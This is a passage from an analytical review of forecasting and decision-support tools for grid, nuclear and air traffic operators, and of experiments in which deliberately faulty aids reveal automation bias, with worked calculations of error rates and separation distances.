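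A day ahead, forecasts may differ on where congestion will occur. Koster and colleagues propose that the operator pick two that differ, ask for the best strategies for each, and then test each set of strategies on the other forecast. At the invented substation, one forecast might be 40 and 80 MW for the two parks, and another 60 and 20 MW. Opening the coupler leads to an N-1 load of 80% in the first case and 120% in the second. Leaving it closed reverses these figures, so neither option is safe in both cases. Opening a coupler takes little time, so the sensible decision is to prepare for both cases and wait.

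Within the day, there is less uncertainty and still enough time to plan. The proposed approach is a staggered plan, with further actions ready in case the first isn't enough. The operator fixes one part of the solution and has the software look for an addition. At the substation, the operator could open the coupler and arrange for the first park to reduce its output to 50 MW if it exceeds that level. The old lines would then stay within their limits even if one of them failed. The operator has to arrange this in time because redispatch involves talking to the producer. The software would keep testing the plan on new forecasts and warn the operator when the plan was no longer sufficient.

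In real time, the operator knows what the problem is and needs one plan quickly. In Koster and colleagues' example, an element has already failed and the grid has to be able to survive a second failure. The operator limits the search to one region and to less than five minutes, then chooses from the results. These limits speed up the calculation, but if the real cause of the problem lies outside the region the operator chose, the search can't find the remedy for it.

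| | Day ahead | Within the day | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | High | Medium | Low |
| Aim | Plans for different forecasts | A plan with backup actions | One plan, quickly |
| Operator's part | Recognise patterns and trends in the congestion | Set priorities and refine the plan | Limit the search and carry out the plan |
| Software's part | Search under several forecasts | Search from a starting point the operator has fixed | Search fast |

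These proposals would correct a weakness of the present tool, which has the operator choose the data and then only look at results. They would also let operators use their own knowledge. For example, an operator who distrusts a producer's schedule could ask what happens if the producer delivers 70 MW after all.

The proposed screen has a timeline from the present to 48 hours ahead, with the selected plans below it. In the version in Koster's thesis, the operator can also go back through earlier forecasts to see how the expected congestion has changed and whether each update has made a plan more or less effective. This resembles the display by Kelley and Prosin that kept old predictions on the screen, but it mainly compares forecasts with later forecasts. A plan that has worked under the last six forecasts deserves more confidence than one that works only under the latest. But all six would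 have looked equally good if each had included the producer at 0 MW.

So far this is only a design, and Koster and colleagues report no test with users. For the thesis, a researcher from TenneT and the lead engineer of the optimisation tool reviewed the screens in hour-long online sessions. Operators were too short of time to take part. Both experts liked being able to follow plans over time, which the engineer compared to watching rain clouds move on a weather radar. He was less convinced that operators should steer the search, because he thought an optimiser should ideally do the whole job once somebody has set its limits. That would save operators work on most evenings, but it would give them less practice in working out why a plan succeeds, which they need when a forecast is wrong.

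## Testing an action before carrying it out in nuclear and air traffic control

GridOptions supplies the options, but the TenneT operator who faced the unforecast overload tested his own ideas before switching anything. Goillau called this kind of testing exploratory prediction. Air traffic controllers in Britain have had a tool for it since 2011, and a research group at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea is developing one for nuclear control rooms. Exploratory prediction might protect against over-trust, since an operator who has to propose an action first has no ready-made answer to accept.

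### Checking a nuclear operator's actions

In an emergency, nuclear operators follow written procedures that tell them when to open a valve, start a pump or trigger a safety system. A wrong action can quickly make matters worse. *Framework for Operator Manipulation Validation System using Plant Parameter Prediction* (Bae and Lee, 2019) proposed software to catch such errors early enough to reverse them.

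The software makes two forecasts. One starts from the plant as it is, including whatever the operator has just done, and the other from an assumed plant in which the operator did something else. The software then compares the forecasts on the plant's critical safety functions, which are the things the plant must keep doing to protect the reactor, such as removing heat. If the operator's version is worse, a pop-up window reports an error and shows both forecasts. The assumed plant depends on the procedure:

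| Current step of the procedure | What the operator does | Assumed plant for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Operate a device | Operates it | None, no check |
| Operate a device | Operates a different one | The procedure's action instead of the operator's |
| Operate a device | Nothing | The procedure's action carried out |
| No device to operate | Operates one anyway | The operator's action undone |
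| No device to operate | Nothing | None, no check |

An operator who follows the procedure gets no check. That is reasonable if the procedure suits the accident, but a crew that has misdiagnosed the accident and opened the wrong procedure could work through it without a warning.

Bae and Lee also point out that the forecasts assume no further actions. If an operator opens a relief valve to lower the pressure and plans to close it two minutes later, the forecast is calculated with the valve still open, so the software may report an error that the operator was not going to make.

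In *Operation validation system to prevent human errors in nuclear power plants*, Ahn, Bae and colleagues (2022) describe a later design with two filters. The first compares the action with the procedure, and the second compares the effects on safety. They call the system a "concealed intelligent assistant" because it shows nothing unless a mistake is likely to harm the plant. This is meant to spare operators extra mental work.

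### Two curves for one valve

To test an action before carrying it out, operators need a forecast within seconds. Engineers have accurate programs for simulating the heat and fluids in a reactor, but simulating the whole plant takes too long. Bae, Kim and Lee (2021), in *Real-time prediction of nuclear power plant parameter trends following operator actions*, therefore trained neural networks on simulated emergencies. The best was a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which keeps a running memory as it reads a series of measurements.

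That network draws one curve for each measurement, which can be hard to interpret. If the reactor is leaking coolant and the operator opens a relief valve, a falling temperature could be due to the leak, the valve or both. In *Deep Learning Model for Predicting Future Trends of NPP Parameters*, Jung, Bae and Lee (2024) added a second curve that shows what would have happened without the last action. In their example, opening the valve was a mistake. The temperature of the returning coolant falls on both curves, but faster with the valve open, so the operator can see that the valve is speeding up the cooling.

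Two networks produce the curves. Both read 109 values, including temperatures, pressures and the states of valves and pumps, and forecast 25 of them in 30-second steps up to ten minutes ahead. The first network receives only readings from before the action and predicts the curves that would follow if the action were not taken. The second receives those curves together with readings from just before and just after the action, so it has to learn only what the action changes.

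The researchers trained the networks on more than 1,150 simulated runs of three kinds of accident: coolant leaks, broken steam generator tubes, and unnecessary reactor shutdowns. They tested them on 35 other runs. The errors below are on a scale where 0 is a measurement's lowest value and 1 is its highest.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| With the action, 2021 network | 0.0055 | 0.0195 |
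| With the action, 2024 network | 0.0056 | 0.0193 |
| Without the last action, 2024 network | 0.0094 | 0.0291 |

For a temperature that varies over 200 degrees, the second row corresponds to an average error of about 1.1 degrees. The root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight, would be almost 4 degrees. The two figures would be equal if all the errors were the same size, so most errors must be tiny and a few much larger. The average is also lower because it includes the present moment, whose values the network has already received.

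The curve without the action is the less accurate of the two, and the operator needs both, because the effect of the valve is the gap between them. If their errors were unrelated, the root mean squared error of the gap would be

$$\sqrt{0.0193^2+0.0291^2}\approx 0.035$$

which is larger than for either curve. The errors are probably related, since one network feeds the other, and might partly cancel. Jung and colleagues don't report the error of the gap.

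Most of the test runs resembled the training runs. The training leaks ranged from 10 to 50 square centimetres in steps of 10, and most of the test leaks fell between those sizes. A few tests went beyond the training range, with a leak of 60 square centimetres and three broken tubes instead of one or two. No test involved a fourth kind of accident, so the errors don't show what the curves would look like in one.

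### Before the action or just after it

The second network needs readings from after the action, so it forecasts the result of something the operator has already done. But in the screen that Jung and colleagues sketch, the operator selects a candidate action, and a pop-up window shows the two curves as a last check before the operator confirms it. Jung and colleagues don't explain where the later readings would come from at that point.

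The software could enter the valve as open, as Bae and Lee change the states of devices in their assumed plant. But the pressures and flows would still be those of a plant with the valve closed, and that combination is probably unlike anything in the training data. Like the forecast at the solvent tank, this one would also assume that the valve opens. After the action, readings that did not change might reveal a stuck valve. The later forecast could therefore be more trustworthy, but the operator would get it 30 seconds too late to prevent the mistake.

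The group has since tried forecasting much further ahead. In *Optimizing Latent Dimension for Long-Horizon Forecasting in Nuclear Power Plants*, Jung, Bae and Lee (2026) predict the same 25 measurements over two and a half hours from five readings taken six seconds apart. Because this requires 37,500 values, one network learns to compress whole sets of curves into a short list of numbers, and another predicts the list. With 24 numbers in the list, 98.5% of the curves counted as successes, compared with 89.3% with four numbers, which also made some curves too smooth.

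A forecast curve counted as a success if no more than a tenth of its points fell outside a tolerance of plus or minus 10%. A tenth of a two-and-a-half-hour forecast is 15 minutes, so the forecast could miss a ten-minute surge in pressure and still count as a success. The network also has no separate input for an action the operator is considering, though Jung and colleagues mention assessing such actions as a future application.

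Neither of their papers reports a test with operators, nor does Bae and Lee's. The numbers measure how well the networks imitate a simplified simulator. They don't show whether a licensed crew would notice the gap between two curves in an emergency, or act on it correctly. Abbas and colleagues summarise an experiment by Hsieh and others with 32 graduate students, in which an aid that identified abnormal situations reduced errors and decision time by 25% each. That result supports giving novices help with diagnosis, but it is little evidence about forecasts, because the aid did not predict the results of actions.

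The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that participants in a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency wanted fixed rules or physics models to back up AI output in high-stakes decisions. A rule could, for example, reject any pair of forecast curves that shows higher pressure with a relief valve open than with it closed. This rule would catch only absurd forecasts but would work within the few seconds available.

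### One probe, step by step

Air traffic controllers can test an instruction before they give it. On long-distance routes, they commonly keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and a conflict is a predicted breach of that minimum. Software for medium-term conflict detection checks for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, according to *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* (2025), an article in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary. AIN's *Eurocontrol upbeat over conflict-resolution tool* (2007) describes the version from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe. This version calculates each aircraft's path from its flight plan, its performance and the weather, then refines the path by monitoring the actual flight.

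A what-if probe runs the same calculation on an instruction that the controller hasn't given yet. Suppose an eastbound flight at 33,000 feet asks to climb to 37,000. A northbound flight at 37,000 feet will cross its path in about ten minutes. Both fly 8 nautical miles a minute, and the northbound one will reach the crossing point 30 seconds after the other. With the kind of tool described in SKYbrary's *Probe (What-if) Controller Tool* (2025), the controller would proceed like this:

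1. *Propose.* The controller picks 37,000 feet and starts a probe instead of entering the new level. On some systems, the right mouse button does this and the left one makes the real change.
2. *Calculate.* The software creates a temporary path that includes the climb and checks it against the other flights. The real path stays as it was.
3. *Compare.* The screen shows the actual and the hypothetical situation together. After the climb, the two aircraft would pass 2.8 nautical miles apart at the same height.
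4. *Revise.* The controller cancels the first idea, tries 35,000 feet and finds no conflict.
5. *Commit.* The controller confirms the new level with a second input and gives the pilot the instruction.

The 2.8 miles come from a formula for two aircraft that cross at right angles at the same speed:

$$d=\frac{v\,\Delta t}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here $d$ is the closest distance, $v$ the speed and $\Delta t$ the time between their arrivals at the crossing point. Half a minute at 8 miles a minute is 4 miles, and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 2.8 miles.

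Before the first click, the controller had to decide that a climb was worth considering, choose a height, and be unsure enough to check it. The software supplied the distance, which is hard to judge by eye ten minutes ahead. It also checked all the other flights it was tracking, so it could have revealed an aircraft the controller had overlooked.

The controller had to think of 35,000 feet. The controller would also have to think of the alternative, which is to keep the eastbound flight at 33,000 feet for about eleven minutes, until the other flight has passed, and then let it climb to 37,000. The pilot might have preferred that, but a controller who has found one conflict-free solution has little reason to look for another.

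The forecast is also less certain than an ordinary conflict warning because nobody has given the instruction yet. If the northbound flight were a full minute behind, the formula would give a distance of 5.7 miles and the probe would show no conflict. But if a headwind then delayed the eastbound flight by 15 seconds, the distance would shrink to 4.2 miles. SKYbrary advises against relying on a probe when a mile or two would decide whether there is a conflict.

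### Results from Swanwick

NATS, the main provider of air traffic control in Britain, introduced a set of tools called iFACTS at its Swanwick centre at the end of 2011. According to NATS's *Automation and ATC* (2015), controllers can use iFACTS to test a change of level, heading or speed and see the predicted separation before making it. The tools forecast up to 18 minutes ahead. In 2013, NATS reported that iFACTS had raised airspace capacity in 2012 by an average of 15%, and by as much as 40% in some sectors, without more operational staff or new routes. Delays for which NATS was responsible averaged 1.4 seconds per flight that year, the lowest since its records began in the mid-1990s.

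These are the company's own before-and-after figures, from an article about winning an award for the system. They also cover more than the probe, because iFACTS automatically detects conflicts and warns controllers when an aircraft departs from its instructions. Before the launch, FlightGlobal reported plans to introduce iFACTS as the centre replaced paper flight strips with electronic ones. Any of these changes could have contributed to the 15%.

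If NATS raised capacity because the tools save time, then controllers in a full sector use some of that time to handle more aircraft. This benefits airlines and passengers, but it leaves controllers less of the saved time for checking the forecasts.

Other evaluations provide less evidence of the what-if probe's effect. EUROCONTROL tested conflict detection for two years in control centres at Maastricht, Malmö and Rome, and concluded that warnings up to 20 minutes ahead helped controllers plan, according to FlightGlobal. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks* describes simulations and a trial alongside live traffic for a European research programme, in which controllers had better situation awareness and kept aircraft further apart. But the trials combined the probe with several other tools, so they can't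 show how much the probe contributed.

### Whether proposing first keeps judgement active

A controller using a probe has to propose an action but doesn't have to predict its result. One who expects a conflict at 37,000 feet and then probes that level is testing a mental picture of the traffic. If the probe shows no conflict, either the picture or the software is wrong, and the controller has a reason to find out which. A controller who instead tries one level after another until the probe shows no conflict has judged very little, despite proposing every action, and is using the probe much like a tool that recommends actions.

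A designer could ask controllers to state the result they expect before they see the forecast, as some experimenters ask people to give their own answer before seeing an aid's answer. Few controllers would have time for this on a busy shift. A probe already requires two inputs, and its calculation may take several seconds. According to SKYbrary, that may be too long for people who switch quickly between tasks. Controllers may therefore skip the probe when traffic is heaviest. They may also stop using it if it often reports conflicts that don't exist.

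Some evidence suggests that the source of an idea affects how people treat it. In an earlier project, controllers were more willing to accept a computer's solution if it matched their own way of solving the conflict. But they sometimes rejected their own solutions when they wrongly believed the computer had produced them. Westin, Borst and Hilburn set out to explain these rejections in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. With a probe, controllers know the idea is their own, so they won't reject it out of distrust for a machine, but they may not scrutinise it enough. Rouse found that people look for evidence that confirms their guess, and this applies to a favoured climb as much as to a suspected fault.

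Options that nobody proposes are a harder problem, because testing ideas faster doesn't produce better ones. The SESAR trials included a "what-else" tool, which looks for alternatives to the controller's idea, and found it especially important in dense traffic, when controllers have the least time to think of alternatives. But the tool also takes over some of the controller's work of proposing options.

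In a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, Klomp explored a compromise, a display that shows the limits of what an aircraft can do and marks the areas that other traffic blocks. The controller still has to devise a manoeuvre but can see all the space available for one. I expect this to preserve more of the controller's judgement than a ranked list would, though the blocked areas depend on predicted paths, as a probe does.

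Operators may also mistake a clean result for permission, when it means only that the model predicts none of the problems it checks for. *Section 1. ERAM*, part of the US instructions for controllers, warns that the American conflict probe uses standard radar separation and ignores cases that need more, such as those involving an Airbus A380. Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy point out in *Uncertainty-aware conflict detection algorithm and conflict area visualization for air traffic controllers* that traditional conflict detection also leaves out uncertainty about how aircraft will move. If the screen shows only whether there is a conflict, a predicted distance of 5.7 miles between aircraft looks the same as one of 57. Showing the distance, as iFACTS does, at least lets the controller see which clearances would bring aircraft close together.

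The concealed assistant for nuclear plants makes this harder because it displays nothing when it finds no problem. The screen may be empty only because the action matched the procedure, or because the networks were not trained on that kind of accident, yet the operator may take it to mean that the action is safe.

How much the software's check helps depends on whether operators keep checking for themselves. Suppose an operator and the software each catch nine out of ten harmful actions, and their misses are unrelated. Then only one harmful action in a hundred gets past both. If the operator stops reviewing and relies on the software, one in ten gets through, the same as without the software. A simulator study could test for this by deliberately making the software miss some harmful actions and comparing how many of those actions operators catch with and without it.

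## Experiments in which the aid was wrong

In several experiments, researchers deliberately made a decision aid fail and counted how many people noticed. Most of these aids diagnosed faults or told people what to do rather than forecasting the results of several options, so the findings apply only partly to option forecasts. The most detailed experiments come from process control.

### One wrong diagnosis in nineteen

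Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. The system controls the oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks and sets off an alarm. The operator then has to identify the fault, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. The screen hides each tank, flow meter and graph reading until the operator clicks on it, then shows it for ten seconds. This let the researchers record what each person looked at before deciding.

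The participants were 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group had no aid. The second saw a diagnosis of each fault, and the third also saw a list of recommended actions. The fourth had an aid that carried out those actions once the participant confirmed them. All the participants had spent a session learning to find the faults without help and had passed a test. The researchers told those with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check every diagnosis.

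The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and the next one wrongly. Of the 42 participants with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Without an aid, 13 of 14 participants identified the same fault correctly. The readings clearly contradicted the aid, so the 18 participants who accepted its diagnosis made commission errors in the strict sense.

It doesn't follow that the aid made the students worse at the job as a whole. Someone who accepted every diagnosis without looking would have been right 18 times out of 19, or 95% of the time, while the group without an aid averaged 91% over the same period. If $r$ is the share of correct diagnoses and $c$ the share of wrong ones that people catch, their overall accuracy with the aid is

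$$A=r+(1-r)\,c$$

provided that everyone who rejects a wrong diagnosis then finds the right one. With $r$ at 18/19 and $c$ at 24/42, accuracy comes to about 98%. The harm was concentrated in the one fault that the aid got wrong, where accuracy fell from 93% without an aid to 57% with one. A manager who looked only at the average would see an improvement.

If people caught 57% of the wrong diagnoses however often the aid was wrong, the formula implies that the aid would have to be right about 79% of the time to match the 91% that people achieved alone. The true break-even point may be lower, because people probably catch more errors when errors are common.

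### Looking without seeing

While the aid was right, the students who had one still opened 93.5% of the readings they needed to confirm its diagnoses. Over time they looked at fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but kept looking at the essential ones. They checked slightly less when checking took more effort, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough and 91.1% when they also had to adjust something in the system to tell two faults apart. On those hardest faults, the group whose aid carried out the actions skipped more steps than the others, mostly the adjustments.

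Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped any of the readings needed to detect the error. The other 11 had opened them all. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, whereas those who missed it spent the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it had looked at the numbers without taking them in.

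To find out, they ran a second experiment with 88 students. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and the researchers asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it, six of them without checking everything. Of the five who had checked everything, four couldn't correctly report what they had seen, and the fifth knew about the contradiction but followed the aid anyway. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four couldn't recall all the necessary readings.

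When questioned after the decision, three of the students who accepted the aid's diagnosis said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the diagnosis implied, although it had been much lower. Some may have read the flow correctly and later misremembered it to fit the diagnosis. Either way, a log of clicks or eye movements can show that an operator looked at a reading, but not that the operator understood it. At the solvent tank, a note telling the operator to check the nitrogen flow would likewise help only if the operator then took in that the flow was zero.

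A display could require the operator to type in the flow before it marks the valve's forecast as confirmed. That would make it harder to look at the display without reading the number, but the operator would have to type it in every time, including the many times when the valve works.

### What an earlier failure changes

The second experiment also tested whether people become more careful after an aid has been wrong. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start, then either five or twenty correct ones, then another wrong one. The other half did not receive the first wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

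The earlier failure also had a lasting effect on checking. Among the students who worked through twenty correct diagnoses, those who had seen the aid fail opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, against 92.0% for the rest. In this task, they didn't take significantly longer to decide. Their trust ratings dropped sharply after the failure and slowly recovered, but their checking didn't become less thorough as their trust recovered. A questionnaire on trust, like the one TenneT's operators filled in, is therefore a poor substitute for recording what people check.

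Manzey and colleagues expected more people to accept the wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones. Among participants who had not seen the aid fail earlier, six of 22 accepted it after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 after twenty, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two hours may be too short for a reliable aid to make people careless.

An aid can also fail by not reporting a fault. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 students on an earlier version of the life-support simulation and excluded one who didn't follow the instructions. During training, the aid failed to report two of ten faults for half of the students. The others received only a warning that it might fail. In the test that followed, the aid reported nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned,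 80% didn't notice the missed fault before it became critical, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. After experiencing this one missed fault, the warned students did almost as well as the others. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22% and 18%.

At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted it. The training made no difference. The students who had experienced missed faults watched the system more closely when the aid reported no fault, opening 19 readings a minute instead of 14, but checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Wrong diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more carefully, but didn't make them watch the system more closely when the aid reported no fault.

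| Experiment | People with an aid | Earlier errors by the aid | Accepted the final wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | Missed faults only | 74% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | None | 43% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 44 | None | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 44 | One wrong diagnosis | 5% |

None of these percentages is a general rate of over-trust, because results vary widely among similar students in similar simulations. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), which reports the second experiment, puts the earlier results from this line of research at between 20% and 75%. The comparisons within each experiment are more informative and suggest that people learn which part of an aid to distrust. A tool with option forecasts can give a wrong forecast, leave out a good option, or fail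 to show a problem it doesn't model, such as the overheating bearing in the solvent tank's pump. Training with one of these failures probably gives little protection against the other two.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) are more pessimistic about training in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They conclude that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Their conclusion about instructions fits the Berlin experiments, where every participant had been warned. Exposure to a real failure was much more effective, although two of the 44 people exposed to one still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

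Similar problems also appear outside process control. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave half of 80 student volunteers an automated aid in a basic flight simulator. The volunteers with the aid had a much lower response rate than those who relied only on their instruments.

### Status displays and commands

If people tend to accept wrong answers, a designer might give them information and leave the decision to them. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) reports a test of this idea with pilots. Ice can form on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, and the correct response depends on which. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that identified the type of icing,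 and nine had a command display that also recommended what to do.

Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, both groups did worse than the pilots with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Manzey and colleagues explain that the pilots mostly erred by following the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Sarter and Schroeder recommend status displays for high-risk work, including process control, unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable.

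Manzey and colleagues summarise a 2007 experiment in which Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern with a military command task. One aid organised information, and three supported the decision to different degrees. All four aids improved decisions when the aid was right and made decisions less accurate when it was wrong. Accuracy fell most when the aid named a single best decision.

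In a talk at NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021), Wickens compares this pattern to felling trees. Just as taller trees fall harder, people lose more when an aid fails if it does more for them when it works.

The first life-support experiment doesn't fit this pattern. The wrong diagnosis misled 43% of the students who saw only a diagnosis, 50% of those who also saw recommended actions, and 36% of those whose aid would also carry out the actions. The differences were not significant, and with 14 people in each group, the highest and lowest rates differ by only two people, so the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also have doubts about applying such models to real control rooms, which is another reason not to treat the lumberjack pattern as a law.

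The source of the error may also matter. All three life-support groups saw the same wrong diagnosis, and anyone who believed it knew which repair to order, so the recommended actions added little to the mistake. Pilots with a status display still had to decide how to fly the aircraft, and its movements could make them doubt the diagnosis while they decided. Leaving the last decision to a person gives some protection if the person still has to work out what to do after seeing the aid's diagnosis, and if something can contradict the aid during that time.

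### What predictions do when they are right

Predictor displays, which have also been tested in experiments, are closer to option forecasts. In *Predictive Features of a Cockpit Traffic Display* (Wickens and Morphew, 1997), flight instructors had to avoid another aircraft in a simple simulator. There were 15 pilots according to the method section, but 18 according to the abstract. Each flew 60 short scenarios, and in nine out of ten of these the other aircraft was on course to come within 3 miles horizontally and 1,500 feet vertically.

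The basic display had a line showing where the pilot's own aircraft would be over the next 45 seconds if it kept its speed and heading. A second version added a similar line for the other aircraft. A third also had a pointer, called a threat vector, that showed when and in which direction the two would come closest. Both additions helped pilots keep their distance, and pilots rated their workload lower with them. The additions didn't slow pilots' detection of faint targets at the top of the screen, a task that stood in for looking out of the window.

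The line for the other aircraft did not substantially change the kinds of manoeuvre pilots chose, but the threat vector led them to turn left or right more often. These turns were effective, although the display never recommended them. A prediction can therefore change which action people choose just by making one aspect of the problem easier to see. A wrong threat vector could have led pilots to make a bad turn in the same way.

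In *Predictive Information*, Trujillo, Bruneau and Press gave six pilots and six non-pilots a forecast much like the solvent tank's predicted trend. The display showed how many minutes and seconds remained until a reading in one of an aircraft's systems would reach its alert level. The participants had to find the failing system while keeping a moving target centred with a joystick. On average, they noticed failures after 33 seconds with the prediction and 64 seconds without it. They also started the corrective checklist about half a minute earlier with the prediction.

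Wickens and Morphew designed that experiment so that every prediction was accurate. The results therefore show what people gain from good forecasts, but they can't be used to measure over-trust.

If the other aircraft suddenly turned by 30 degrees, then after 45 seconds it could be about 2.1 nautical miles from the position shown by the cockpit predictor, a large error when the aim is to stay 3 miles apart. This calculation assumes that the aircraft flew at 325 knots, the speed the pilots were told to hold, and so covered about 4.1 miles in that time. But the pilot would see the aircraft leave its predicted line almost immediately, and the display would draw a new one.

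### Between information and advice

When one option looks better in every respect, a wrong forecast can steer an operator's choice as firmly as wrong advice. A table of option forecasts, like a status display, gives information without recommending an action, but how much choice it leaves in practice depends on the numbers. In the solvent tank's table, opening the nitrogen valve is forecast to keep the pressure steady without reducing output, while the other options are forecast to lead to an alarm. An operator who reads the table carefully will open the valve, as will one whose screen simply says "Open the nitrogen valve".

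The table is closer to plain information when the options involve a trade-off. If one plan at the Dutch substation has a slightly lower load and another needs less switching, operators have to choose according to their own priorities. An error of a few percent in one forecast might then not change their choice. The findings on command displays therefore probably apply best to tables in which one option is clearly better, and the findings on status displays to tables in which none is. Highlighting the best value makes the table more like a command, even if the designer only meant to make it easier to read.

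People may also be unable to catch an error in an option forecast until they act on it. With the Berlin diagnoses, every fault in the life-support system had symptoms that the students could check before they ordered a repair, but the stuck nitrogen valve has none until somebody tries to open it. More people might therefore take the wrong action with a forecast than with a diagnosis, through no fault of their own, so a fair experiment would have to measure what they do after that action.

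At that point, a forecast has an advantage over a diagnosis or a command because it gives a number and a time, which the operator can compare with the live reading. An operator told only to open the valve doesn't know what pressure to expect. But the comparison may come late, as it does at the tank. Operators may also fail to make it, just as the students looked without taking in what they saw.

### Radiologists and everyday questions

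More recent experiments with AI advice mostly confirm the older results, and some involve professionals. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a study by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

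The two groups were less than three percentage points apart before the fall and more than 25 apart after it. Experience made people better at resisting the AI's mistakes, but even the most experienced got more than half of those cases wrong. This supports the idea that experienced control-room operators would follow bad advice less often than students, but it also suggests that a control room can't rely on experience alone. Operators might do better than the radiologists if they have a single reading that would settle the matter, like the nitrogen flow, because the radiologists had none.

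*Source-Dependent Deference* also cites an experiment by Gaube and others, who gave participants advice written by humans and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the participants' decisions significantly worse whichever label it had. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a more general readiness to accept advice.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments that measured how often people declined to answer questions, which the older experiments didn't. People with access to AI advice that was usually wrong almost never declined. When nothing depended on accuracy, they answered more questions than people without advice but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers they knew or could have worked out.

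An operator who is unsure can wait for another reading, call the solar park or send someone to look at the valve. A table of forecasts could discourage this, because each row already shows a predicted outcome. Adding a row for finding out more, with the time it would take and what would happen to the pressure meanwhile, would at least keep that option on the screen.

People relied on the AI less and overruled it more often when the researchers rewarded accuracy. The students in the Berlin experiments received a fixed payment, so they may have been less careful than operators responsible for a real plant. Operators may therefore over-trust the aid less than the students did, though their busier shifts and far greater experience of the aid being right could have the opposite effect.

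### Judging first, and knowing what the aid knows

One remedy is to have people decide before they see the aid's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for security flaws in software, reviews research on human users and reports that this reduces over-reliance. It calls this a type of "cognitive forcing", meaning a step in the procedure that makes people think for themselves. The main drawback is that it takes more time.

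Judging first can also go wrong when the person and the aid make the same mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, cites an experiment in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in tissue samples. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's wrong estimate, it reinforced that estimate. The researchers called this false confirmation and were surprised to find that time pressure weakened it.

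An operator should trust such agreement more if the two judgements are independent. Suppose an operator picks the better of two plans 90% of the time and the software does so 95% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on the better plan in 85.5% of cases and on the worse one in 0.5%, so about one agreement in 170 is wrong. If instead they use the same production schedule, and errors in it make them both wrong in 4% of cases, they agree on the better plan in 89%, so about one agreement in 23 is wrong. The agreement looks equally convincing to the operator in both situations. An operator who wants to judge first should therefore start from information the software doesn't use, such as the live data or a call to the producer.

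Giving people a single figure for an aid's reliability helps them little, because they need to know when the aid is likely to fail. A label of "95% accurate" would have been correct in the first life-support experiment, but it wouldn't have helped anyone recognise the one wrong diagnosis. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness when working with AI recommender systems* describes an experiment on this problem, in which people and a recommender system made a high-stakes decision together. The researchers varied the system's reliability and how much of the relevant information behind its suggestions they gave people.

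With this information, people had better situation awareness, performed better and were less likely to rely on the system when they shouldn't. They could also tell when to trust it. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* presents this as a method that works with any kind of model, because people see the inputs and don't need to understand the calculation. At the solvent tank, the equivalent display would list what the forecast takes into account, so the operator could see that nitrogen flow isn't included. At the Dutch substation, it would show each producer's declared output next to its current output. The added information would make the screen fuller, and someone would have to choose which of a model's many inputs to show.

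Explanations are less dependable. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the aid's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Similarly, people in the life-support experiment checked less thoroughly as checking became harder. A designer who wants operators to check a forecast may therefore do better to put the relevant reading beside it than to explain how the model reached its result.

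### Skills after the aid is switched off

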